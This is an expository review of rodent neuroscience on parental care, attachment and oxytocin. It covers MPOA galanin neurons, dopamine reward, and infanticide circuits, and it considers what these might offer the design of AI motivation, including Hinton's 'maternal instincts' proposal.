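# Mammalian attachment and caregiving circuits as a model for AI motivation

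## What drives, rewards and attachment are

Some AI researchers are asking whether the brain systems that make a mammal care for its young could guide the design of an AI system's motivation. The question has become topical because Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since August 2025 that machines more intelligent than people will need something like "maternal instincts". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) recounts, however, that he said in November 2025 that work on the idea had not really begun. Neuroscientists have traced parental care in rodents to identified groups of cells, so there is now at least the outline of a mechanism to copy.

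Most mammals are helpless at birth and die unless an adult feeds, warms and protects them. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) describes parental care in rodents as carrying stray pups back to the nest, grooming and nursing them, and building the nest. In most mammals only mothers provide care, and males take part in just 3–5% of species. In 30–50% of species, some individuals other than the parents help, which biologists call alloparenting. Since mothers, fathers and helpers perform much the same acts, Jamieson and Kohl doubt that each role has its own circuit. They favour one shared circuit that hormones and experience engage to different degrees. The same animal may tend pups at one time and ignore or attack them at another.

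### Attachment, caregiving and the pair bond

In psychology, "attachment" means an infant's lasting tie to a particular carer, which is narrower than the everyday sense of any affectionate tie. The infant tries to stay close to the carer and is distressed when they are separated. Stress or discomfort activates the attachment system. A reliable carer serves as a "safe haven" to turn to in distress and a "secure base" from which to explore, terms that *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) takes from attachment theory.

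Caregiving is behaviour that protects, feeds or comforts a dependent individual, and the motivation behind it. It does not require a bond with a particular infant. Virgin female mice, for example, will look after pups they have never met. A ewe, however, learns the smell of her own lamb in the hours after birth. Jamieson and Kohl describe an experiment in which applying a local anaesthetic to part of the amygdala during those hours disrupted the ewe's later recognition of her lamb's odour. Some species therefore add an individual bond to the general readiness to care, and a designer who wants to copy "maternal care" has to decide whether to copy the bond as well.

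The pair bond is a lasting preference between two adult partners, and prairie voles are the standard laboratory animal for studying it. It probably evolved from mother–infant bonding, according to *The Neurobiology of Love and Pair Bonding from Human and Animal Perspectives*. The two kinds of bond share circuits in the amygdala and the reward system, and both depend on dopamine and oxytocin. *Proximate and Ultimate Perspectives on Romantic Love* reviews this overlap but adds that some of the circuits do not appear to be involved in human romantic love. Results from vole partners are therefore indirect evidence about human couples, and even less direct evidence about parents.

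AI proposals draw on different parts of this. Hinton's would copy caregiving, with the AI as the mother. The simulations in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) would too, by making one agent's need part of another agent's own drive. Reser's *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory, Mental Imagery* (2022) starts from the infant's side. Reser wants an AI to form a secure attachment to its human companions while it still depends on them. He also wants it to look after people later, but that is a different motivation, and a child's attachment to its parents does not obviously produce it.

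Two further proposals cast the AI as a child, but they draw more on the idea of an upbringing than on any brain system. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) proposes that humans act as parents and loosen control as the AI matures. In Balogh's scheme, a "mother" network teaches a "child" network to put other people's welfare before its own reward, so the result is again caregiving. *Eigenism* (2026) opens with adults who reorganise their lives around an infant, but it recommends a deep relationship between an AI and one particular human, with a shared private history, which is closer to a pair bond. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's reward function, would copy none of these three bonds as such. In *Social drives 1*, he focuses on a general drive behind sympathy and the wish for approval, and supposes that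 love has a separate circuit.

All of these concern the AI's motivation. A larger literature applies attachment theory to people's feelings about chatbots. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) found no published work that applied the theory to how a model relates to its users.

### Hunger, food and reward

An animal burns energy all the time, and its brain works to keep the store near a set level. Physiologists call this homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a mathematical theory of motivation on it. They call the target level the set point and define *drive* as the distance of the animal's present state from it. The *reward* of a meal is the amount by which the meal lowers the drive:

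reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the set point is 10 units of energy and the drive is the square of the difference between the animal's energy and the set point. An animal at 4 units has a drive of 36. A snack worth 2 units takes it to 6 units and a drive of 16, so the reward is 20. For an animal at 8 units, the same snack cuts the drive from 4 to 0, so the reward is 4. An animal already at 10 would overshoot and its drive would rise from 0 to 4, so the snack would count as a punishment. This is why Byrnes insists that reward is a signal in the mouse's brain, not the cheese itself. Eating cheese probably produces that signal if the mouse is hungry.

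The rule that turns situations into such scores is the *reward function*. *Reinforcement learning* is the process of finding out, by trial, which actions bring the most reward over time. Formally, the learner tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one moment and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Many versions learn from the *reward prediction error*, the reward that arrives minus the reward the learner expected. Unexpected food at the end of a corridor gives a positive error, and the animal values the corridor more next time. Once it fully expects the food, the error is zero and it has nothing more to learn there.

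The theory fails without discounting. If the discount factor γ were exactly 1, the rises and falls in drive would cancel, and the total reward would be the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal that starved for a week and then ate its fill would collect as much total reward as one that ate every day. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward also minimises the discounted sum of deviations from the set point.

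### The same terms for a mother and a pup

A mother rat's internal state changes the value of a pup much as hunger changes the value of food. The pup's smell, sound and touch are infant cues, and her state, altered by pregnancy, birth and nursing, determines how strongly they motivate her. Reaching the pup is rewarding. Female rats press a lever to get access to pups, and Jamieson and Kohl cite work in which they pressed more for pups than for cocaine. *Wired for motherhood* describes an experiment by Hauser and Gandelman in which lactating mice pressed for pups at a far higher rate than virgins.

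There is good evidence that mice literally use reinforcement learning when they learn to retrieve pups. A stray pup grows cold and gives ultrasonic calls, and an experienced female fetches it back. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *A dopaminergic reward prediction error signal shapes maternal behavior in mice*, followed females as they got better at this. In the key test, described by Shea (2026) in *Complementary influences of noradrenaline and dopamine in orchestrating a motivated social behavior*, the team silenced the midbrain's dopamine cells on every other trial, whenever the mouse came close to the pup's starting place. The mice learned much more slowly, but they performed no worse on the silenced trials than on the others. The dopamine signal therefore seems to improve later retrievals rather than drive the current one, and Shea concludes that contact with the pup is the primary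 reward.

It is less clear what serves as the set point. Day and Shea, in *Dopamine dynamics underlying maternal motivation and reward*, describe three possibilities: the mother wants the pup in the nest, where she can nurse and groom it; she wants contact with the pup; or she wants contact first and then, once she has it, the nest. They cite a 1973 experiment in which Van Hemel let virgin female mice choose between a lever that gave them a pup behind a barrier and one that gave them a pup they could carry to a nest. The mice consistently preferred the second lever, so being near a pup was evidently not enough for them. But a pup without a barrier also offers fuller contact, so the result does not settle which of the three possibilities is right.

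A programmer can avoid the uncertainty by writing the set point in. Yoshida and Man define an agent's drive as

D = D(own) + w × D(partner)

where w, the coupling weight, is 0.5. With the numbers used above, a partner at 4 units adds 18 to the agent's drive, and giving that partner the snack earns the agent a reward of 10. No such equation is known for a mother rat.

### The parts of the brain involved

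Five regions come up repeatedly.

- The **hypothalamus**, at the base of the brain, tracks the body's internal state and houses drives such as hunger. The medial preoptic area (MPOA), the hub of parental care, lies at its front.
- The **brainstem**, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, runs reflexes and ready-made movements, including the arched posture of a nursing rat.
- The **midbrain dopamine system** sends dopamine from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens and other targets, and adjusts how much the animal values what it has just done. (The midbrain is strictly the top of the brainstem.)
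- The **amygdala** helps to mark smells and sounds as attractive or threatening.
- The **cortex** learns to recognise things, such as a pup's call, and to plan.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes groups brain areas by function. He calls the hypothalamus and brainstem the steering subsystem, the mostly inborn source of the reward function, and puts the cortex, the amygdala and several other areas in a learning subsystem that starts out nearly blank. The division is useful, but inborn circuits can still change. Jamieson and Kohl stress how much pregnancy and experience remodel the parental cells of the hypothalamus.

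Hormones cause much of that remodelling. A hormone is a chemical that travels in the blood and acts on distant tissues; a neuropeptide is a short chain of amino acids that nerve cells release to change the activity of other nerve cells. Oxytocin is both: in the blood it contracts the womb and ejects milk, and in the brain it affects how readily a female responds to young. Oestradiol and progesterone are hormones but not neuropeptides, and the order in which they act matters. In female rats without ovaries, oestradiol shortens the delay before they begin to care for pups, and a smaller dose of oestradiol is enough if they first receive progesterone for four to ten days.

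### Inborn goals, learned means and evolution's criterion

Hunger is inborn, but people learn to want to open the refrigerator because doing so has led to food. Byrnes reserves "desire" for learned attractions like this and notes that they last only as long as they keep predicting reward.

Parental care also has an inborn layer and a learned one, although researchers draw the line between them in different places. One preprint that Jamieson and Kohl discuss found that young mice abruptly begin to care for infants between the fourteenth and fifteenth day of life, whatever their earlier social experience, so the behavior seems inborn. Shea, however, writes that virgin females and even first-time mothers typically don't respond to a pup's calls at first, and learn only over time to connect the calls with a pup in need. The mothers in *Wired for motherhood* picked pups up as soon as they had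 sniffed them. Perhaps responding to a pup at close range takes less learning than responding to a distant cry.

Natural selection shaped both layers. According to Jamieson and Kohl, it favours parental care when investment in present offspring raises lifetime reproductive success more than other uses of the same time and energy. The mother wants her pup warm, quiet and in the nest, and doesn't calculate her reproductive success. An animal could not learn from reproductive success directly, according to an essay on Byrnes's theory in the magazine Asterisk, because by the time it had learned that something was fatal, it would be dead. Animals instead evolved intermediate rewards for food, warmth, play and company.

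*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) formally separates reward from fitness. A fitness function, the analogue of reproductive success, measures how well an agent has done, while a reward function is what the agent learns from. The best reward function is the one that leads a learner to the highest fitness, and it need not resemble the fitness function. Van Hemel's virgin mice, for example, were motivated to press a lever for pups, although doing so could not have given them any descendants.

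An AI designer's position is similar to evolution's. The designer has a criterion, such as keeping people safe, must choose a reward function that serves it, and then has to accept whatever desires the system learns. Whether the brain is a useful model for this depends partly on what kind of AI gets built. Byrnes expects general intelligence to come from brain-like systems that keep learning under a steering subsystem. The Asterisk essay concedes that if large language models are enough to reach general intelligence, his account has little to offer AI safety.

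### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments on circuits, drugs and genes can test whether something is *necessary* for a behaviour by removing it and seeing whether the behaviour stops. The results can be inconsistent. Destroying AgRP neurons, the hunger cells of the hypothalamus, made adult mice eat less or even stop eating in some experiments but not all, according to *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice*. An animal may also stop for an irrelevant reason, such as weakness. The classic studies of the MPOA largely ruled this out, because damage there abolished retrieval, grooming and nest building in female rats without gross defects of movement or perception. Separation studies apply the same logic to infants by removing the carer.

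Researchers can test whether a group of neurons is *sufficient* to produce a behavior by activating it. Activating AgRP neurons makes a full mouse eat voraciously. *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa?* reports that it also triggers learned food-seeking and is unpleasant for the animal when there is no food. These cells therefore produce something much more like a drive than a chewing reflex. Artificial stimulation can mislead, though, because its effect can depend on its strength. In male mice, weak activation of one group of amygdala cells promotes the grooming of pups, while stronger activation of the same cells can trigger infanticide.

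Human evidence is mostly correlational. Mothers' reward regions often respond more to their own infant than to a stranger's, but researchers cannot tell from a scan whether that response causes the care or results from it. Field studies of when animals give or withhold care have the same limit. Theories and simulated agents show what is possible in principle. If Yoshida and Man's agents share food under a given rule, then that rule can produce sharing, whether or not any brain uses it. Tests on language models are direct evidence about those models and must be judged separately from the biological evidence, because a model can behave like a caring parent without having anything that works like a hypothalamus.

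## Circuit experiments on parental care in rodents

Most of what neuroscientists know about how a brain produces parental care comes from destroying, silencing or activating small groups of brain cells in mice and rats, then watching how the animals treat pups placed in their cage.

In the oldest method, lesioning, the experimenter destroys a small brain region with an electric current or a toxin and checks what the animal can no longer do. A current also cuts nerve fibres passing through the region, so the cells responsible for the lost behaviour may lie elsewhere. Some toxins avoid this by killing only cell bodies. Kurachi, Shinozuka and colleagues (2023) point out in *Distinct roles of amylin and oxytocin signaling in intrafamilial social behaviors* that neighbouring areas may also adapt and reorganise after permanent damage. In their experiments on marmosets, they used muscimol, a drug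 that silences cells temporarily, and compared the same animals with and without it.

Cell ablation is more selective. Researchers breed mice in which only one type of cell makes an enzyme called Cre, then inject a virus carrying a toxin gene that works only where Cre is present. The toxin kills those cells and spares their neighbours. The same method can put other genes into the chosen cells. If the gene encodes a light-sensitive channel, an experimenter can switch the cells on for seconds at a time with light from an optical fibre (optogenetics). If it encodes an artificial receptor, an injected drug can switch them on for longer (chemogenetics). Other versions of both methods switch cells off.

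Circuit experiments can show that cells are necessary or sufficient for care only in a particular test and with the rest of the brain in place. A review titled *Parenting* goes further and argues that behaviour arises from activity across the whole brain, so no single group of neurons can be necessary or sufficient for it. It is safer to read "necessary" as "care got much worse without these cells" and "sufficient" as "care became much more likely when they were active".

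### Detecting a pup

A mouse can hear and smell a stray pup from across the cage, but she can touch it and detect its non-airborne chemicals only when she reaches it. These senses partly compensate for one another. Jamieson and Kohl cite a 1956 study of rats by Beach and Jaynes, in which losing one sense had little effect on how mothers responded to their young, but losing two or more caused severe deficits.

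Mice fit this rule less well. Damage to the main olfactory system alone impairs their care, especially retrieval. Female mice also need the left auditory cortex to recognise pup calls and find a calling pup efficiently. In rats, numbing the area around the mouth impairs retrieval. So the overall response to pups is robust, but a particular act can depend heavily on one sense.

Pup odour and calls together attract mother mice more than either does alone, and they activate more cells in the medial preoptic area (MPOA). One pathway out of the MPOA is more selective, responding to live pups and their odour but not to recorded calls or pup-like objects.

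A pup's chemicals can also provoke an attack. The vomeronasal organ, a second organ of smell in mice, detects various substances, including some in pup saliva. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) tested virgin males that lacked a gene this organ needs. Normal virgin males typically attack pups. Many of the mutants instead retrieved and groomed pups and crouched over them in the nest, though less than mutant females did. The males evidently had a working caregiving circuit that vomeronasal signals normally suppressed.

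Mating has a similar effect, but it takes weeks. In the same study, normal males still attacked pups one to two days and ten to twelve days after mating. At 17 to 20 days, just before their own pups were due, none attacked and half showed care. By 25 to 27 days, all of them showed care.

### Evaluation in the amygdala region

Smell signals then travel to the medial amygdala and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a neighbouring structure closely linked to the hypothalamus. In these regions, cells that promote care lie beside cells that suppress it. Damage to the medial amygdala leads male rats that would otherwise kill pups to care for them, whereas damage to the bed nucleus disrupts pup retrieval in mother rats.

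The bed nucleus also sends signals about distress calls to the lateral habenula, a small area involved in unpleasant experience. Jamieson and Kohl report that the habenula cells on this pathway encode negative feeling and are active while a female retrieves a pup. Destroying the habenula in first-time mothers disrupts retrieval and nest building. A pup's cry may therefore work partly as something unpleasant that the mother can end by fetching the pup. Drives work this way in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, where the reward is the fall in the drive. But virgin females also find the calls aversive, and an animal can escape an unpleasant sound by walking away, so something else has to make the mother prefer fetching the pup.

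### The MPOA and its galanin neurons

The medial preoptic area (MPOA) appears to play a large part in parental care. Lesions there can stop nearly all care in rats, with similar results in mice, sheep and marmosets, but smaller effects are also common. In *Effects of medial preoptic lesions on placentophagia* (1979), some mother rats with lesions were slow to retrieve pups and build a nest, others had trouble only with the nest, and none had difficulty licking their pups. The exact location of the damage may explain these differences. According to *Neurobiology of Maternal Behavior in Nonhuman Mammals*, lesions of one lower part of the preoptic area in mice disrupt nest building but not retrieval, while lesions of the central part disrupt every maternal behaviour.

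Kurachi and colleagues silenced the same central part in older siblings of newborn marmosets, which normally help carry the infants. In tests with a single infant, the siblings took longer to pick it up, carried it less and rejected it more often. Their contact with the rest of the family didn't change, so they had not become less sociable in general. The result was weaker in the family cage, where the drop in carrying was statistically significant only after the team excluded one animal. That animal had spent most of a session huddled with its relatives while the infant climbed across them.

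The MPOA also contributes to mating, body temperature and sleep. To find out which of its cells matter for care, Wu and colleagues compared the cells active when male mice tended pups with those active when they mated. About 70% of the active cells overlapped when a male repeated the same behaviour, compared with only 20–30% when he did one and then the other. Between a third and just under half of the cells active during care made galanin, a small signalling protein, and no other marker the team tested identified these cells as well.

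The team then used the toxin method to kill an average of about 60% of the galanin neurons in the MPOA. Virgin females of this laboratory strain usually look after pups, but those that lost more than half of their galanin neurons showed much less care, and many attacked the pups. Most mothers with similar losses failed to retrieve their pups. Among males tested three weeks after mating, only 2 of the 14 with such losses behaved like fathers, compared with 9 of 12 controls.

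Killing about 70% of a different type of MPOA cell had no effect on the males' parenting, which is a good control for the damage itself. But among 23 virgin females, the number of surviving galanin neurons correlated only loosely with time spent on maternal behaviour, with a correlation of 0.46 that accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Males without these neurons also mounted females less, so the neurons are not involved only in parenting.

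In the opposite experiment, Wu and colleagues gave virgin males the light-sensitive channel and turned on the light whenever a male touched a pup with his snout. Six males attacked pups in 18 of 19 trials without light, but in only 2 of 18 with it. With the light on, they groomed the pups at length.

In *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour* (2018), Kohl, Babayan and colleagues found that the galanin neurons receive input from more than 20 brain areas and form largely separate pools, each of which sends its fibres to a different place. They tested three of the pools with light. To measure motivation, they put a climbable barrier between the mouse and the pups and counted how often the mouse crossed it.

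| Where the fibres go | Effect of activating them | Effect of silencing them in virgin females |
|---|---|---|
| Periaqueductal grey, a midbrain area that organises movement | More grooming and sniffing of pups; fewer attacks by virgin males; no change in barrier crossing | Less grooming and sniffing |
| Ventral tegmental area, the source of the dopamine signal | More barrier crossing; no change in how the mice treated the pups | Less barrier crossing |
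| Medial amygdala | Almost no change towards pups; less fighting between males | No clear effect |

In the barrier test, activating the pathway to the dopamine system made virgin males climb over to the pups more often, but they still attacked the pups when they got there. A motive to reach an infant can therefore exist without a disposition to treat it well. Kohl and colleagues note that the two normally occur together, because the galanin neurons are active only during parental behaviour unless an experimenter intervenes.

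### Why a mother works for pups

In the standard account, which Jamieson and Kohl adopt with some caution, the MPOA makes pups attractive by indirectly engaging the dopamine system. Miyamichi (2024), in *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*, explains that the relevant MPOA neurons inhibit non-dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area. Those cells probably inhibit the dopamine neurons, so inhibiting them lets the dopamine neurons fire.

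Rats with little dopamine respond less to pups and retrieve them poorly. Blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a main target of dopamine neurons, also reduces retrieval and licking in mother rats. In a 1999 experiment by Keer and Stern, however, the same treatment lengthened nursing once someone had placed the mother over her pups. Dopamine seems to matter for the active parts of care and much less for crouching still over a litter.

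Bar-pressing experiments also separate the motivation to care for pups from the acts of care. Lee (1999), in *Mother rats bar-press for pups*, first trained female rats to press a bar for Froot Loops. After the rats gave birth, each press delivered a pup down a chute instead. MPOA lesions reduced both pressing and ordinary care in the home cage. Lesions of the nucleus accumbens impaired home-cage care but left pressing intact. However, *Neurobiology of Maternal Behavior in Nonhuman Mammals* reports that accumbens lesions reduce pressing. The evidence for the MPOA is thus more consistent than the evidence for the nucleus accumbens, the part of the reward system that textbooks usually emphasise.

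The comparison with cocaine needs care because Jamieson and Kohl describe it in terms of how often rats pressed a lever, whereas the 2005 paper they cite is about preferences for cues associated with pups or with cocaine. Mattson (2001), in *Comparison of two positive reinforcing stimuli*, had already adapted a place-preference test to compare these preferences, and Pereira and Morrell (2020), in *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli*, describe a later version in detail.

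The test box had two distinctive side chambers with a neutral one between them. On each of four days, a new mother spent two hours apart from her eight pups, then an hour with them in one side chamber. Later the same day, she received a cocaine injection and spent 30 minutes in the other side chamber. On the eighth day after giving birth, she could move freely through the box for an hour, with neither pups nor cocaine present, while a computer recorded where she spent her time.

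Pereira and Morrell chose a cocaine dose of 1 milligram per kilogram because it split the mothers fairly evenly between the pup chamber and the cocaine chamber. They reported that 5 milligrams produced the strongest preference for a cocaine chamber, so a claim that mothers prefer pups to cocaine means little without the dose. *What can challenging reproductive contexts tell us about the rat's maternal behavior?* reports that mothers prefer the pup chamber particularly in the first week after birth. The experiments do establish that, for a new mother, pups are a reward comparable to an addictive drug. Pereira and Morrell also silenced parts of the frontal cortex before the test and concluded that one of them, the infralimbic cortex, biases the choice towards pups.

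### From motive to movement

The periaqueductal grey, at the core of the midbrain, coordinates many of the movements a mother uses to care for her young. In nursing rats, lesions towards the back of it reduce the arched nursing posture and alter how mothers defend the litter, while lesions further forward disrupt retrieval. Galanin neurons in the MPOA promote grooming through their projections to the periaqueductal grey, and a broader group of inhibitory MPOA neurons that projects there promotes retrieval.

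This circuit also works by removing inhibition. About 90% of MPOA galanin neurons are inhibitory, and Kohl and colleagues found that they connect to inhibitory cells in the periaqueductal grey, so their activity probably allows grooming that is otherwise suppressed. In males, a separate pathway into the same midbrain area promotes aggression towards pups. The frontal cortex helps to order caregiving behaviour. Rats with damage there can still perform the acts of care, but they have trouble putting retrieval and nest building in sequence.

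Researchers know much less about this last stage than about the MPOA. Jamieson and Kohl say that one of the field's main open problems is how a parental state produces particular movements.

### Circuits that oppose care

A mouse that cares for pups also has neurons that can make it ignore or kill them. Killing pups can be evolutionarily advantageous, so this is not necessarily a malfunction. One group of these neurons lies in the perifornical area of the hypothalamus and makes the signalling protein urocortin-3. Activating this group causes neglect and mild aggression in both sexes. Stimulating only its fibres to one part of the hypothalamus makes a mouse investigate pups less, stimulating those to the lateral septum makes it recoil, and stimulating those to the border of the amygdala and hippocampus makes it attack.

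The urocortin-3 neurons receive direct input from cells that drive the stress response, so stress can cause neglect through a short pathway. They also receive direct input from the MPOA's galanin neurons, which are mostly inhibitory and presumably restrain the urocortin-3 neurons when an animal is in a parental state.

Mei, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Antagonistic circuits mediating infanticide and maternal care in female mice*, searched the regions connected to the MPOA for those that drive hostile behaviour towards pups, and found three. The most important cells were in the principal part of the bed nucleus and carried an oestrogen receptor. These cells were active when a female killed pups. Silencing them prevented killing, and activating them caused it.

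According to Miyamichi, the team linked these cells to the MPOA using Rockland-Swiss mice, a strain whose virgin females often kill pups. They found that the bed nucleus cells and MPOA neurons with the same receptor directly inhibit each other. When the team used light to silence the fibres from the MPOA to the bed nucleus, females killed pups, and when they activated those fibres, the killing stopped. Silencing and activating the fibres from the bed nucleus to the MPOA had the opposite effects.

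This kind of mutual inhibition works as a switch. If the MPOA neurons are slightly more active, they suppress the bed nucleus cells, which then inhibit the MPOA neurons less, and the difference in activity grows. The animal therefore tends to end up either caring or attacking, and a modest change in the excitability of either group can reverse the outcome. Motherhood brings such a change, according to Miyamichi, making the MPOA neurons more excitable and the bed nucleus cells much less excitable. Jamieson and Kohl report that the same two cell groups govern the balance in males.

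The circuits for parenting and for attacking pups are not neatly divided, however. Logeman, Horvath and colleagues (2025), in *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, found that androgens, the male sex hormones, act on the preoptic neurons that support parenting and change them in a way that promotes attacks on pups. The urocortin-3 neurons expressed much the same genes in mothers, fathers and virgins of both sexes, even though they are typically active around pups only in virgin males. This difference in activity presumably comes from the signals that reach them.

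### What pregnancy changes

Virgin female laboratory mice often care for pups, but slowly and unreliably. Ammari, Monaca and colleagues (2023), in *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy*, measured how this behavior changes during pregnancy. Virgins took 478 seconds on average to retrieve a pup, while females on the eighteenth day of pregnancy, shortly before birth, took 40 seconds. Practice did not explain the improvement. Females that first met pups on that day showed it too, and females without ovaries did not improve over a similar period of repeated tests.

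The team then deleted the receptor for either oestradiol or progesterone only in the MPOA's galanin neurons. The deletion did not change how virgins behaved, but it stopped pregnancy from improving retrieval or crouching. Giving birth did not compensate for the deletion.

Oestradiol made the galanin neurons quieter at rest but more excitable. Progesterone gave them more dendritic spines, the small outgrowths where a neuron receives input, and more excitatory connections. As a result, fewer galanin neurons were active during retrieval and grooming, and the population responded more strongly and selectively to pups. Ammari and colleagues suggest that this sparse activity drives full parental care. That would explain why Wu and colleagues produced grooming but not the whole maternal sequence when they activated galanin neurons with light. Light excites many neurons at once, and these may not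 be the ones that are active together in a mother.

About a month after birth, hormone levels and the neurons' firing had returned to normal. The additional connections, the selectivity for pups and most of the changes in behaviour remained, although the hormonal signal that produced them had lasted less than three weeks.

Motherhood adds at least one more component to the circuit. Logeman and colleagues recorded from a group of excitatory neurons next to the MPOA that responded to pups in mothers but not in fathers or virgins of either sex. The response peaked within a minute of the pups' arrival and faded. When the team activated these neurons with a drug in seven virgin females, the mice retrieved pups sooner and crouched over them longer. Crouching normally comes well after the response has faded, so the brief signal seems to start a process that outlasts it. Silencing the same neurons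 in seven mothers made no notable difference, so mothers apparently have more than one way to reach the same level of care.

### Hunger and stress

Even an established motive to care competes with other motives. The presence of pups can make hungry mice eat less, and activating certain MPOA neurons suppresses feeding. Hunger can also change how mice treat pups, sometimes lethally.

*Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* (Cao et al., 2025) reports that some virgin female mice that do not normally attack pups did so when deprived of food. AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, inhibited neurons in the medial preoptic area (MPOA) by releasing the signalling molecule neuropeptide Y. Whether a hungry female attacked also depended on her reproductive (oestrous) cycle. MPOA neurons respond to the ratio of progesterone to oestradiol, and females with a low ratio, as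 when they are ready to mate, were less likely to attack. Hunger and the cycle act on the same ion channels in the same MPOA neurons, so the two states combine there before affecting behaviour.

In the experiment, an unrelated need reduced the activity of the female's caregiving neurons, and a previously absent behaviour appeared, even though the pup had not changed and she had no conflict with it. An AI designer would want to rule out a similar accident.

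Stress can have a similar effect. Jamieson and Kohl describe work on virgin female rats that had received hormones to make them maternal. Injecting corticotropin-releasing hormone, which starts the stress response, into the rats' brains made them retrieve and groom pups less, and higher doses led them to kill pups. Mothers are much harder to disturb, and they keep caring for their young through stress around the time of birth. When a threat appears, mouse mothers tend to run towards an exposed pup and carry it to safety, whereas other mice would flee.

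Earlier experience with pups also makes virgin females less likely to attack them. Food deprivation did not make virgin females attack if they were already used to pups, and in rats such experience prevented the killing that the stress hormone otherwise caused. This is perhaps the field's most useful result for making care dependable, because the effect came from contact with pups in females that had never been pregnant.

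### Learning to care

When an experimenter puts pups in with an adult day after day, an animal that at first ignored, avoided or even attacked them starts to retrieve and lick them. Researchers call this process sensitisation. It works in females without ovaries or without a pituitary gland, so neither organ's hormones are essential, and it also works in males. The effect lasts for weeks to months.

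Sensitisation appears to change the ordinary parental circuit rather than build a separate one. Activity in the MPOA rises, and dopamine neurons begin to reinforce contact with pups. At the same time, the pathways that make pups unpleasant become weaker, including the one from the bed nucleus to the habenula that makes a pup's cry aversive.

Virgin female mice that live with a mother and her litter begin to retrieve pups sooner, partly because they see her do it and partly because she herds them towards the pups or the nest. Oxytocin neurons take part in this. Jamieson and Kohl mention a preprint in which watching videos of adult mice in scenes unrelated to parenting also promoted care. If that holds up, some of what looks like imitation may be a general effect of social arousal.

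### Maternal aggression

A nursing mouse attacks unfamiliar adults that come near her litter. The circuit for this runs from the posterior amygdala to the ventromedial hypothalamus, and both the connection and the receiving cells grow stronger during nursing. Prolactin, which stimulates milk production, and oxytocin together activate another group of hypothalamic neurons that are otherwise silent. While these neurons are active, the mother fights instead of retrieving or nursing her pups.

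In mice, hormones that support maternal care also prepare a mother to injure outsiders, though prolactin restrains aggression in one part of the same circuit. Defending the young is part of maternal care, so anyone who wants to copy "maternal instinct" in an AI has to decide what to do about this aggression. An AI that protected one person as fiercely could be a danger to everyone else.

### What a designer could take from this

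The rat's use of several cues to recognise pups is the easiest feature to transfer to AI. A rat deprived of one sense still recognises a pup, so a single missing or misleading signal seldom stops her from caring for it. A system that inferred human need from one measurement, such as a user's stated satisfaction, would lack this protection. Adding more cues only helps if they can fail separately, which they could not if one deception corrupted them all.

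The circuit also has a state that outlasts the cue. Jamieson and Kohl suggest that the galanin neurons mainly encode a state that makes a range of suitable acts more likely, rather than the particular acts themselves. The equivalent in an artificial agent would be an internal variable that persists between observations and shifts many decisions at once. The pregnancy experiments suggest that a temporary intervention could set such a variable permanently, provided that it changes how the system responds to cues and not just its current activity.

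Reinforcement then improves how the animal achieves its goal. If contact with a pup is rewarding, a mouse can learn the route around an obstacle without a detailed inborn programme for finding the pup. Kohl and colleagues' virgin males show the danger of relying on this reward alone, because they were motivated to reach the pups but not disposed to be gentle with them. Rewarding an AI for seeking out people, or for holding their attention, would likewise not give it a disposition to be gentle with them.

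The opposing system is the hardest feature to interpret. No designer would build in a circuit for killing infants, and the evolutionary reasons for one do not apply to an AI. But any agent with several goals has something that competes with care, and tests under comfortable conditions can miss it. Cao and colleagues' hungry female mice would have seemed gentle if tested only after a meal. A useful test would vary the agent's other needs and measure care each time, much as the neuroscientists did. It is an open question whether anything like sensitisation could make an artificial agent's care hold up under such pressure.

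Nearly all of this evidence comes from short tests of laboratory mice and rats in small cages. The strain matters a great deal. Many virgin female laboratory mice tend pups spontaneously, whereas Ammari and colleagues note that most wild ones kill them. In most of the species studied this way, only mothers normally provide care, so the circuits of fathers and helpers are less well understood. Work on sheep and marmosets supports a central role for the MPOA beyond rodents, but it does not yet cover the finer wiring, such as the separate pools of galanin neurons or the switch between care and attack.

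## Drug and gene experiments on oxytocin

Experiments on oxytocin have produced different results depending on whether they used drugs or gene deletion. Oxytocin works by binding to its receptor, a protein on the surface of certain cells. Experimenters can give animals extra oxytocin, block the receptor with a drug, or delete the receptor's gene, and much of this work has used prairie voles. These experiments test whether oxytocin deserves its popular reputation as the "love hormone". If it did, a designer could copy care as a single signal that made an agent kinder when increased and indifferent when absent.

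### Drugs that make or prevent a pair bond

The usual measure of pair bonding is the partner preference test. Johnson, Zweig and colleagues (2024) ran a typical version in *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding*. They housed a male with an unfamiliar female for a few hours, then tethered her at one end of a three-chambered box and a female stranger at the other. The male roamed freely for three hours while an observer blind to his treatment timed how long he huddled with each female. His preference was the time with the partner minus the time with the stranger. The test measures only part of a pair bond, which also includes aggression towards strangers and distress at separation.

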